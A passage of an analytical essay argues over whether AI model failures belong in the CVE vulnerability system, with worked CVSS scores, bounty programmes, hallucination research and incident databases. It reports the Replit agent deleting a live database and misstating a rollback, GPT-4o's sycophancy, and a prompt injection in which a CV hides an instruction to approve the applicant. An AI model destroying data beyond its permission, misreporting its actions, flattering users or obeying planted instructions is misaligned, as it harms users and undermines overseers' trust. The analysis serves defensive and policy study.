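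NTIA, the US agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the researchers, although it thought section 1201 did not apply to most of what they planned. It was concerned that certain prompts might count as getting around a technical measure, and it accepted academics' statements that the law was discouraging their work. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended refusal because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online platforms, and an exemption from section 1201 would not remove them. The Librarian of Congress followed the recommendation and urged Congress to consider the wider issue. Suzy Wilson, an official at the Copyright Office, told IPWatchdog (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024) that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself.

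If bias counted as a vulnerability, researchers would probably still gain no protection for work on most of the models people use. The security exemption covers research on devices the researcher lawfully acquired, or on systems whose owner or operator has given permission. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers meets neither condition if the company objects. Perlmutter's reason for refusing would apply here too, since the company could still close the researcher's account.

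Companies' own promises therefore matter more. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can use to authorise tests of their AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to protect people who study flaws in AI, including AI safety researchers and those who study unintended behaviour that can affect security. HackerOne already had a safe harbour for security research, and it extended protection to AI by writing a second one, without first reclassifying every AI flaw as a vulnerability. Such a promise helps only at companies that adopt it. Where a policy like IBM's is the only one available, a catalogue that listed bias would give the researcher a somewhat better claim to protection, but the company could provide that protection more reliably by adding a sentence about bias to its policy.

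### Safety channels that copy the security process

Some AI companies, most clearly OpenAI, have built separate channels for reports that their security teams would turn away. When Piao and colleagues studied OpenAI's policies in 2025, they counted it among eight companies that sent AI problems to an alternative address and paid nothing for them. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, the programme accepts reports of safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff from both the safety and security programmes review the reports and, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*, can move a report from one track to the other.

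Reporters therefore have somewhere to send a failure, get it reviewed and may be paid for it, without having to show that it is a vulnerability. Transferring reports between tracks is useful for failures that can turn into security problems, such as invented package names. The programme is good evidence that security's methods can work for other failures, but it weakens the case for a shared label, since OpenAI copied the methods without one.

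The programme is much narrower than its name suggests. Its main categories are risks from AI agents, exposure of OpenAI's confidential information, and threats to accounts and the platform. SecurityWeek reports that researchers can earn up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems if they recommend clear remedies. Outside the listed categories, OpenAI considers flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If one of its coding agents deleted a live database, a reporter might meet that test by showing that the agent had access it didn't need. A general tendency to give false answers would probably not qualify, because nobody can name a discrete step that would end it.

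Reproducibility requirements are another obstacle. Under OpenAI's rules, an attack in which hostile text hijacks an agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. If the same rule applied to accidents, it would probably exclude many failures that are rare in any one conversation but common across millions, including a lot of invented package names.

OpenAI pays far more for some deliberate attacks. In 2026, it raised the reward in a private programme from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, meaning a single method that defeats them across a whole set of test questions. The higher reward is defensible given how much harm a biological weapon could do, but it still gives skilled researchers a strong financial reason to look for attacks instead of ordinary failures.

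Anthropic and Google had their own processes for reporting AI problems by 2025, according to Piao and colleagues. Anthropic invited reports of any safety concern about its Claude models and expanded its bug bounty to help strengthen their safeguards. Google sent abuse risks to a dedicated programme, which rated reports by their likely impact and probability. The study classed both companies, along with the travel search company Skyscanner, among nine active supporters of AI reports. Skyscanner gave researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias, a failure that needs no attacker.

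All of these companies had the staff and interest to create a programme, but the businesses through which most customers encounter chatbots often have neither. Piao and colleagues excluded companies that only install a chatbot on their websites, and their preliminary look at smaller vendors with simpler AI products suggested that those vendors had not yet adopted policies on AI problems. A traveller misled by an airline's chatbot would probably find that the airline has no safety bounty, and a CVE entry would not oblige it to create one.

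## What is lost when every failure is described as an attack

Suppose the airline did have a security team, and the team accepted the misled traveller's report. It would first have to describe the failure. Security teams usually describe a problem by who could exploit it, including where an attacker could strike from, what access they would need beforehand, and how much effort it would take. This threat-actor framing suits the rsync overflow, because a server's owner needs to know that any stranger on the internet could use the bug. But nobody attacked the airline when its chatbot invented a refund rule, so these questions have no real answers in that case, and the team might never ask how many other customers the chatbot had misled.

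### Scoring a deleted database

CVSS scores turn this way of describing problems into arithmetic. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives the formula for a widely used version. FIRST is a non-profit that supports computer security response teams and owns the scoring system. An analyst starts with four questions about the attack:

- How remote can the attacker be?
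- Can the attacker expect it to work every time, or does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control?
- How much access must the attacker already have?
- Does anyone other than the attacker have to do something?

Each answer has a fixed numerical value. An attack over a network gets a higher value than one that requires physical access to the machine, because more people could attempt it. The analyst also records whether the damage extends to systems with separate access controls, and rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

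An analyst could try to score the Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database in this way. The harm is fairly easy to rate. The agent revealed no secrets, so the harm to confidentiality is none (0). It destroyed live data that the owner could not use afterward, so the harm to integrity and availability is high (0.56 each). The formula combines these values as 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8064, then multiplies the result by 6.42 for an impact of 5.18.

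The rest of the score measures how easily an attacker could cause that harm. The analyst multiplies 8.22 by the numbers for the four answers. Suppose that the attack comes over a network (0.85), that nobody else has to do anything (0.85), and that the damage stays within one system. If the attack is simple (0.77) and the attacker needs only an ordinary account (0.62), the result is 2.84. Adding the impact gives slightly more than 8.0, and FIRST's rules round this up to 8.1. Other assumptions about the attacker give other scores:

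| Assumption | Impact | Ease of attack | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity, low privileges | 5.18 | 2.84 | 8.1 | High |
| Low complexity, no privileges | 5.18 | 3.89 | 9.1 | Critical |
| High complexity, low privileges | 5.18 | 1.62 | 6.8 | Medium |

Every row describes the loss of the same database, and an analyst could defend any of the three scores. Lemkin had a Replit account, which suggests low privileges, but nobody had to get into an account before the agent deleted anything, which suggests no privileges were needed. Nobody could have counted on the agent to delete the data on demand, which suggests high complexity. The facts of the incident can't determine which score is right, because the rows differ only in what they assume about an attacker who did not exist. The assumption that nobody else took part is also doubtful, since Lemkin was using the agent at the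 time. Changing that assumption alone would lower the first score from 8.1 to 7.3.

FIRST also lets analysts adjust a score for the current likelihood of an attack. If no exploit code exists, the score falls from 8.1 to 7.4, even though the data was already gone. An analyst could just as well choose the top value, which covers widely known problems that need no exploit, and leave the score at 8.1.

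Analysts could answer some of the questions by treating the agent as the attacker, but they would have to take a side in a dispute about models just to complete a form. A better defence of CVSS is that analysts should score the weakness in the platform rather than the accident. If Replit's agent could delete live data, someone might have hidden instructions in its input to make it do so, and all four questions would then have sensible answers. The score would be a fair estimate of how serious such an attack could be, but it would not measure how likely Replit's other customers were to lose data by accident, as Lemkin did.

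The airline's false answer is even harder to score. If it did no harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, the formula gives 0, however many customers lost money. FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", so an analyst might call a false refund rule a small loss of integrity. That would give a score of 5.3, assuming the easiest possible attack. But FIRST rates harm to integrity by how far an attacker can modify data, and the chatbot modified nothing, so 0 is the more natural result.

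FIRST acknowledges these limits. It puts the number of customers, financial losses and threats to life outside the scope of CVSS, and expects organisations to weigh them separately. That is reasonable for the rsync overflow, where an owner considers the score along with several other things. But for a false answer, nearly everything that matters is outside the score.

### Newer scoring systems

CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, describes damage better than version 3.1 but still measures how easy a problem is to attack. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, analysts rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems that depend on it. This could help describe an agent's mistake that spreads from one program to another. But the new version also adds a metric for the conditions an attack requires, and it calls the adjustments for likelihood "threat"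 metrics, which is a new name.

Analysts can now record safety as a supplemental metric, which does not affect the score. SecurityWeek reports that FIRST also added safety to the environmental metrics, which organisations use to adapt a score to their own circumstances. A hospital could therefore give more weight to a fault that might injure patients. But NIST, whose database many people consult for scores, does not provide threat, environmental or supplemental assessments, so anyone who wants more than the base score has to make those assessments themselves. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends doing so, because base scores take no account of where the software runs.

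OWASP is developing a separate system for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The latest draft is dated 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and it recognises accidents much more clearly than CVSS does. OWASP says that an agent may misuse its tools because somebody has tampered with them, because the agent reasons badly, or because a tool's description is ambiguous. In one example, a trading agent misreads an instruction and starts making risky, unauthorised trades. In another, an agent mistakes an instruction to clear a cache for one to delete the root directory, which holds everything on the machine. OWASP allows that either a misreading or an attacker's prompt could cause this, and its references include a news report about a Google coding platform that deleted an entire drive.

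As on OWASP's LLM list, these cases still appear under "Example attack scenarios", and the scoring starts from CVSS 4.0. An analyst then adds ten factors that can make an agent's failure worse. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* lists autonomy, memory and interactions with other agents among them. These factors would matter just as much in an accident, so AIVSS is an improvement. But to score the trading agent, an analyst would first have to invent an attacker for the CVSS part, and would later apply a "threat multiplier".

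### Exploit likelihood and failure rate

Suppose a company's chatbot has 500,000 conversations a month, each with a different person, and gives a harmful answer in 0.2% of them. It harms 1,000 people a month. These numbers are invented, but a company could measure the real ones. CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities would never include this failure, however long it went on, because no attacker was exploiting it. FIRST's EPSS system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability listed in CVE within 30 days. If attackers had nothing to gain from the harmful answers, a correct estimate would be close to zero.

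Security teams have a good reason to pay little attention to failure rates, because a lower rate barely hinders an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose the developer reduces the rate from 0.2% to 0.02%. The chatbot then harms 100 people a month instead of 1,000. But an attacker who wants one particular bad output now needs about 5,000 attempts on average instead of 500, and a script could probably make them in an afternoon.

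The rsync overflow was an emergency for public servers, even though its failure rate in normal use might have been close to zero, because ordinary users had little reason to send a checksum that was too long. A team would put this bug near the bottom of its list if it ranked all its problems by failure rate, and would put the chatbot there if it ranked them by exploitability.

CORTEX (Muhammad and colleagues) counts incidents, which avoids part of this difficulty. But calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of conversations, since forty recorded errors could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. An incident database rarely has that total. The company that runs the chatbot does, so a form for reporting accidents ought to have fields for the company to enter both numbers.

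### Blocking the input or changing the model

People who think of a failure as an attack tend to look for the hostile input and block it. But Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot the kind of question it was meant to answer. Blocking such questions would have prevented the false answer only by leaving customers without an answer.

Some defences against attackers could even make accidental failures worse. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a vulnerability database for AI and describes one remedy that it might list. The technique removes training examples that differ too much from a trusted set, since an attacker may have planted them. But legitimate examples can also be unusual. If few people in a trusted set of voice recordings had a certain accent, the filter might remove other recordings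 of that accent from the training data, and the finished model would recognise those speakers' speech less accurately.

The paper also shows how a catalogue can omit bias even when its designers meant to include it. Fazelnia and colleagues write that an AI vulnerability database must account for biases in training data, but their four classes of weakness concern malicious samples, noisy data, crafted inputs and poor privacy protection. Noise is often accidental, yet their sample entry for that class gives the example of a malicious actor adding it. Their form has a field for how someone can exploit the vulnerability, including the steps an attacker must take. They do see part of the problem. They criticise CVSS for missing harm to the quality of decisions, and say that better measures need more research.

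Bias is difficult to describe as an attack because it may not be visible in any single event. Suppose that 50,000 of the chatbot's 500,000 conversations are in a minority language, and that 550 of the 1,000 harmful answers occur in them. The failure rate is then 1.1% for speakers of that language and 0.1% for everyone else. Each wrong answer looks much like the others, and nobody did anything unusual to get it. Someone has to compare the two groups to find the problem, and a step-by-step account of how to produce one bad answer would not lead anyone to do that.

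The framing can also affect who gets the blame. An attack implies a culprit, and if there is no outsider, the blame may fall on the user who typed the last message. A developer can then say that the user prompted the model badly, though it may matter more why an ordinary prompt led to so much damage. Blaming the model, as Air Canada tried to do, has a similar effect. Calling an agent "rogue" or "malicious" may distract from the company that trained it and the company that gave it access to a live database.

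### From AI safety to AI security in Britain

The words a government chooses may affect which failures its experts study. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle spoke of people who would use the technology against the country. The announcement also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

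A public body with limited staff has to set priorities, and the government could defend choosing the dangers that could kill many people. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, but the government's 2023 launch plan for the institute had included tests for biased outputs. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said he was deeply concerned that the new scope explicitly left bias out.

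The institute kept working on failures without a human attacker. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. So "security" still covered models that might act against their operators, and the failure that the government ruled out did not resemble an enemy. This fits the worry about threat-actor framing fairly well, but it is weak evidence that the word caused the change, because ministers may have settled their priorities first and then picked a name to match. Diplomacy may have played a part too, since the government announced the new name days after an international summit in Paris where the American vice-president had criticised excessive caution about AI.

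### Models as insiders

People who favour the security approach can reasonably reply that security teams already deal with accidents, because they have to protect organisations from their own staff. An employee with access to important systems may steal data, delete it by mistake or fall for a fraudulent email. The organisation can't know in advance which will happen, so it limits what each person can do. If the same controls work whatever the cause, it may not matter much that the language of security suggests an attacker.

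Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies already handle such actors by establishing each person's identity, restricting their permissions, logging what they do and limiting how far any damage can spread.

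Nadella places the controls outside the model, following a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. The company decides what the model may reach and do, regardless of what the model's developer has promised. Every meaningful action leaves a human-readable record that nobody can alter. An authorised person can stop the model mid-task, which Nadella compares to an emergency brake. Something other than the model also checks its work.

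These measures would have helped Lemkin a lot. With restricted permissions, the agent could not have deleted live data, whatever made it try. An independent record would have shown what happened without anyone having to trust the agent's account, so the agent's false statement about the rollback would have mattered less. The insider analogy therefore answers much of the objection about CVSS, because people can see that the agent had too many privileges without deciding which ones an imaginary attacker had.

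Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some AI agents at work "may become double agents", a phrase that suggests betrayal. It also recommends treating AI as a teammate rather than a threat, and says that proper controls can protect organisations. A reader could easily come away thinking about spies, even though the practical advice would suit a careless agent as well as a treacherous one.

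The analogy helps less when the harm comes from a model's answer. A chatbot, like a customer service worker, can misstate a refund rule without any special access. A second model could check the answers and catch some of these errors, but different models can make the same mistake, as they do when they invent the same package names. Nadella also warns that using one opaque model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes".

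More generally, controls limit the damage without explaining or correcting the behaviour. Nadella begins by "setting aside the hard problem of alignment" and says that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. That is a fair way to decide what a company should do immediately, but organisations don't manage human insiders by access controls alone. If a careful employee suddenly deletes a database, the manager asks why, and may find that the instructions were confusing or the training was poor. The company that uses a model usually can't retrain it, and the developer, who can, may never hear of the problem.

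The insider analogy also leaves out a difference in scale. An employee's bad habit is a problem for one employer, but a model with the same habit may be used by thousands of companies, each of which would have to contain it separately. If the developer corrected the habit, or even made it rarer, all of them would benefit.

Nadella proposes that, after an incident, companies share what went wrong, which controls failed and how to prevent a repetition. This would help if they also described what the model was trying to do and how often it happened. But when controls work, there may be no incident to disclose. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a database, the customer loses nothing and may see no reason to tell anyone. The attempt is then recorded only in that customer's logs, and the model's developer does not learn about it.

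## Whether a model failure can be patched, counted and closed

Suppose a developer learns that its model keeps trying to delete customers' databases and sets out to fix the problem. The software industry's standard process is to find the defect, identify the versions that contain it, write and test a fix, and then treat the matter as closed. Developers fixed the rsync overflow this way, and anyone who doubted the fix could read the new code or send the server an overlong checksum and check that the server rejected it.

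The patchability assumption is the expectation that every catalogued problem is a discrete defect that a fix can close. It comes from practice more than from the CVE rules. Rule 4.2.7 recommends an ID whether or not a fix exists, and the CVE Program has a tag, "unsupported-when-assigned", for records that cover only products that no longer receive fixes. But CISA sets deadlines, and many organisations write policies, on the assumption that somebody can fix the problem. A security team with such a policy could do little about a failure that nobody knows how to fix, except keep recording an exception.

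Some accidents are easy to reverse, and at least one very common kind of attack may never have a complete fix, so whether a failure can be patched is a weak reason to keep accidents off the CVE list while including attacks.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o accidentally made ChatGPT too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and noticed the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although there was no attacker, the fix reached users faster than most security patches do.

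But the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A reward signal is a score used in training to make a model more likely to produce some responses than others. One of the new signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had no single defect to fix, such as a faulty line of code, so it withdrew the whole update, along with any improvements.

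The affected version is easier to specify, because a CVE record can identify a product by dates as well as version numbers. But users had little chance of knowing they had a new version. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and its release notes contained too little information. The behaviour may also have varied between users, since ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

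OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It then began adding sycophancy tests. Without them, OpenAI could return the model to its earlier behaviour by rolling back the update, but no one could use a passed test to show that the problem was gone. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice about the rollback, said that the company was still testing new fixes.

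The rollback was quick because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and could switch its 500 million weekly users back without any action on their part. If OpenAI had published the model for download, it could have offered a replacement but could not have recalled the copies. OpenAI also had a recent version that behaved better, but for many failures no such version exists.

### Why models still give false answers

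Developers can't fix hallucination by rolling back to an earlier version of a model, because no version was free of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays don't. If the text mentions somebody's birthday once or not at all, nothing else in it helps the model tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

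Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks. In one, the model writes statements. In the other, it sorts statements into valid ones and errors, from a pile that is half of each. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both corrections are small for birthdays, since there are far more wrong dates than right ones and pretraining tends to produce good calibration. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones at all will get half of them wrong, and the formula then says that nearly every birthday it writes will be false. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong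 after pretraining. This would happen even if every statement in the text were true.

But a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, so developers could in principle train models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with only a 10% chance of being right still raises its expected score by guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

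"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer scores 1 point and "I don't know" scores 0. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. Giving a model access to search also reduces hallucination, but ordinary scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

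Two papers suggest that hallucination is hardly a single defect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes it as the equilibrium of a scoring rule, which more data would not remove. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes a baseline rate of hallucination to fundamental limits and imperfect data, and says that developers' evaluation methods can raise it.

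*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a stronger result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. If the proof is right, developers cannot eliminate hallucination and should aim to manage and disclose it. This does not really conflict with the point about abstaining, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, and "I don't know" is usually a mismatch. The theorem also doesn't establish how frequent the remaining errors must be, and users are much better off with errors in one answer in a million than in one in ten.

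Hallucination rates have fallen a lot. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. In June, *Bigger models are not the way*, by the blogger arrowtsx (2026), listed rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the test, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). The two versions may not be strictly comparable, but the results fit the claim that models can learn to abstain.

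The harm may still have grown. Voss cites a public tracker that had listed 1,598 US court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Lawyers may be using these tools more, and judges may be checking more carefully. A catalogue entry for hallucination would have stayed open throughout this period, and its status would not have reflected either the falling rates or the rising number of cases.

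### Prompt injection may have no complete fix

Prompt injection has an attacker, and it is no easier to close than a failure without one. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter asks a model to assess a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the application, the model may follow it. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions. Both measures help, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated.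 Organisations should design for the remaining risk, and if they cannot tolerate it, a language model may be the wrong tool.

Some developers reply that no security fix is perfect and that a defence that works 99% of the time is still worth having. Willison (2025), who writes about software and AI, disagrees. Parameterised queries protect a database completely against SQL injection when programmers apply them correctly, and correcting a reported mistake restores that protection. Willison thinks that no activity that relies on databases would be safe if this defence worked only 99% of the time.

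Willison's standard is sound against attackers, who can keep trying, but much too strict for accidents. If a chatbot harms 1,000 people a month by mistake, a remedy that prevents 99% of the errors spares 990 of them. A security team using his standard might correctly refuse to call this a fix, but the remedy would be worth far more than many patches that close a vulnerability completely.

Developers can also block particular uses of prompt injection. David C recommends a simple rule from an online discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading email from strangers would then lose access to any tool that strangers should not control. If a CVE entry concerned that access, the vendor could remove the access, name the corrected version and test the result. Replit could do much the same for an agent that deletes data by accident.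 Whether or not there was an attacker, vendors can therefore usually close an entry about a product's permissions, but they usually cannot close one about a model's tendency.

In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Securing AI*, a study of how disclosure would have to change for machine learning. The study found that patches for models often fixed only part of a vulnerability and could be expensive or make the model perform worse. It recommended that disclosures emphasise mitigations over patches and inform users as well as vendors. CSET also noted that a fault might exist in one customer's model but not another's, because companies often tailor models to each user.

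CSET's advice was about attacks, but it applies equally well to accidents. CSET also expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users, which has only partly happened. OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update for everyone at once, without users having to install anything. But companies that connect agents to their own databases have to decide what those agents may access.

### What a passed test can show

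When a failure happens only some of the time, even a good test leaves doubt about whether a fix worked. The imaginary chatbot has 500,000 conversations a month, and 0.2% of them contain a harmful answer. Suppose its developer retrains the model, tries 600 new conversations and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^600. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.5%.

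Statisticians' rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. For the 600 trials here, that limit is 0.5%, which is higher than the original rate of 0.2%. At 0.5%, the chatbot would harm 2,500 people a month, compared with 1,000 before the retraining. If the retraining had changed nothing, the chatbot would still have had about a 30% chance of passing the test, since 0.998^600 is about 0.30.

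| Rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | People harmed per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 600 | 2,500 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 100 |
| 0.002% | 150,000 | 10 |

These tests are also hard to pass. If retraining cut the rate to exactly 0.02%, the developer should expect three harmful answers in 15,000 trials and would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. Showing that the chatbot improved is much easier, because the old version would have given about 30 harmful answers in the same number of trials. The developer could therefore support the statement "reduced from about 0.2% to about 0.02%" with a practical number of trials, but could not establish that the failure was "fixed".

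The calculation assumes that the trials resemble what customers ask. Asking the reported question 600 times would show little about other questions, even very similar ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question six times.

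The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. With four tries at each of the four questions in a family, its average chance of getting all 16 answers right was 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that earlier models got wrong, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. In most of the families where any given top-12 model failed, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant of a spatial puzzle. A developer who retested only a different variant could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

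Some of the failures were as reproducible as ordinary bugs. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and a few repeated tries would show whether retraining had fixed one of those. The other half came from questions that the model sometimes got right. Most of the models solved something in all 136 families when given 16 tries at each, but Kelly and colleagues still reported a 95% interval for that perfect result that began at 97.3%.

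Partial remedies would complicate the CVE list too. If a fix is incomplete, rule 4.2.8 lets a CNA treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability or keep the existing ID. That choice matters little for a program like rsync, where incomplete fixes are rare. But if each release of a model halved the same failure rate, every fix would be incomplete. For models with identical histories, one CNA might record ten vulnerabilities and another only one.

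### Counting bugs in the Linux kernel

The CVE Program already has a supplier that lists bugs without first showing that an attacker could use them. In February 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, became a CNA and began assigning IDs to most of the bugs they fixed. Their documentation explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident when the bug is fixed. They chose to be overly cautious, and the project now issues thousands of IDs a year.

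Companies that review every CVE entry complained about the extra work, much of it on bugs that probably never threatened them. The records also generally came without a severity score. The kernel's developers replied that they cannot know how each person uses the kernel, which runs on everything from phones to supercomputers. A bug that is harmless in one setting may be serious in another. They advise users to install the regular stable updates, which contain all the fixes, instead of picking individual fixes. Anyone who thinks a CVE ID is unwarranted can ask the project to withdraw it.

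A similar argument could favour listing model failures. Invented package names turned out to be exploitable, and other false answers may be too, in ways nobody has noticed yet. If the kernel's developers can list a bug because it might matter, a model's developer could list a failure for the same reason.

The comparison with the kernel project fails because models are fixed differently. The kernel project assigns IDs automatically only after a fix has reached a stable version, and it identifies each problem by the code change that fixed it, so in effect it counts fixes. Users may find thousands of entries annoying, but one update deals with many of them. A model's developer has no comparable list of changes to count, because a single round of retraining alters a huge number of behaviours at once, usually without removing any of them completely.

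### More than 100,000 entries in a year

The CVE list was growing faster than expected in 2026 even without ordinary model failures. In February, FIRST forecast about 50,000 new entries for the year. The researcher Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. The total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

NIST could not keep up with enrichment, its term for adding scores and other data to the records. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, NIST said that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. In April 2026 it announced that it would enrich only records that met certain criteria and list the rest as lower priority.

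Gamblin does not see the growth as a crisis. He argued in a July talk at the CVE Program's forum, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", that CVE exists to name things. More organisations now report vulnerabilities, so the list includes problems that once went unrecorded, and only a small share of them need urgent action. If he is right, naming model failures too might do little harm, since a name does not oblige anyone to act.

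Many people at the forum were less relaxed. In a survey during the event, some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and participants described backlogs, delayed records and burnout. The biggest burden was checking whether reports were valid. Jessy Ayala, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, said that some reports written with AI refer to files or functions that do not exist in the project, so hallucination is already wasting the time of the people who run the CVE process. Ayala's team is building a tool that checks for these false references before a maintainer reads the report.

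Gamblin is right that a long list of names is not dangerous in itself, but someone has to do a lot of checking before adding each name. Model failures would probably take longer to check than most software bugs, because it takes thousands of conversations to confirm even a doubling of a chatbot's failure rate from 0.2% to 0.4%.

Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said it copes with the volume of vulnerabilities by using AI to write fixes and releasing them frequently, because engineers can spend longer arguing about whether a vulnerability is exploitable than fixing it. People review all of the fixes, and about 80% need no changes. This is close to the kernel developers' advice to install everything and worry less about each entry, and it can work for a very long list if its entries have fixes. But an airline cannot install an update that stops its chatbot from ever inventing a refund rule.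 That entry would stay on the airline's list after every round of patching, and somebody would have to keep deciding whether the chatbot was still worth the risk.

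## What AI incident databases record instead

AI incident databases record events, such as the conversation with the airline's chatbot that cost Jake Moffatt money. That conversation was over within a day, while a CVE entry for the chatbot might never close. An editor starts with the harm and works back to the AI system that contributed to it, without needing to find a defect, an attacker or a fix.

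CVE was one of the models for the AI Incident Database. According to Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, another came from aviation, where fatalities have fallen eightyfold since 1970. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the database's goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur.

### Near misses and attackers

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to include harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". Their main test of the AI system's role is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

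A near miss counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that notices the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. This rule leaves out some useful warnings, such as a permission check blocking an attempted deletion.

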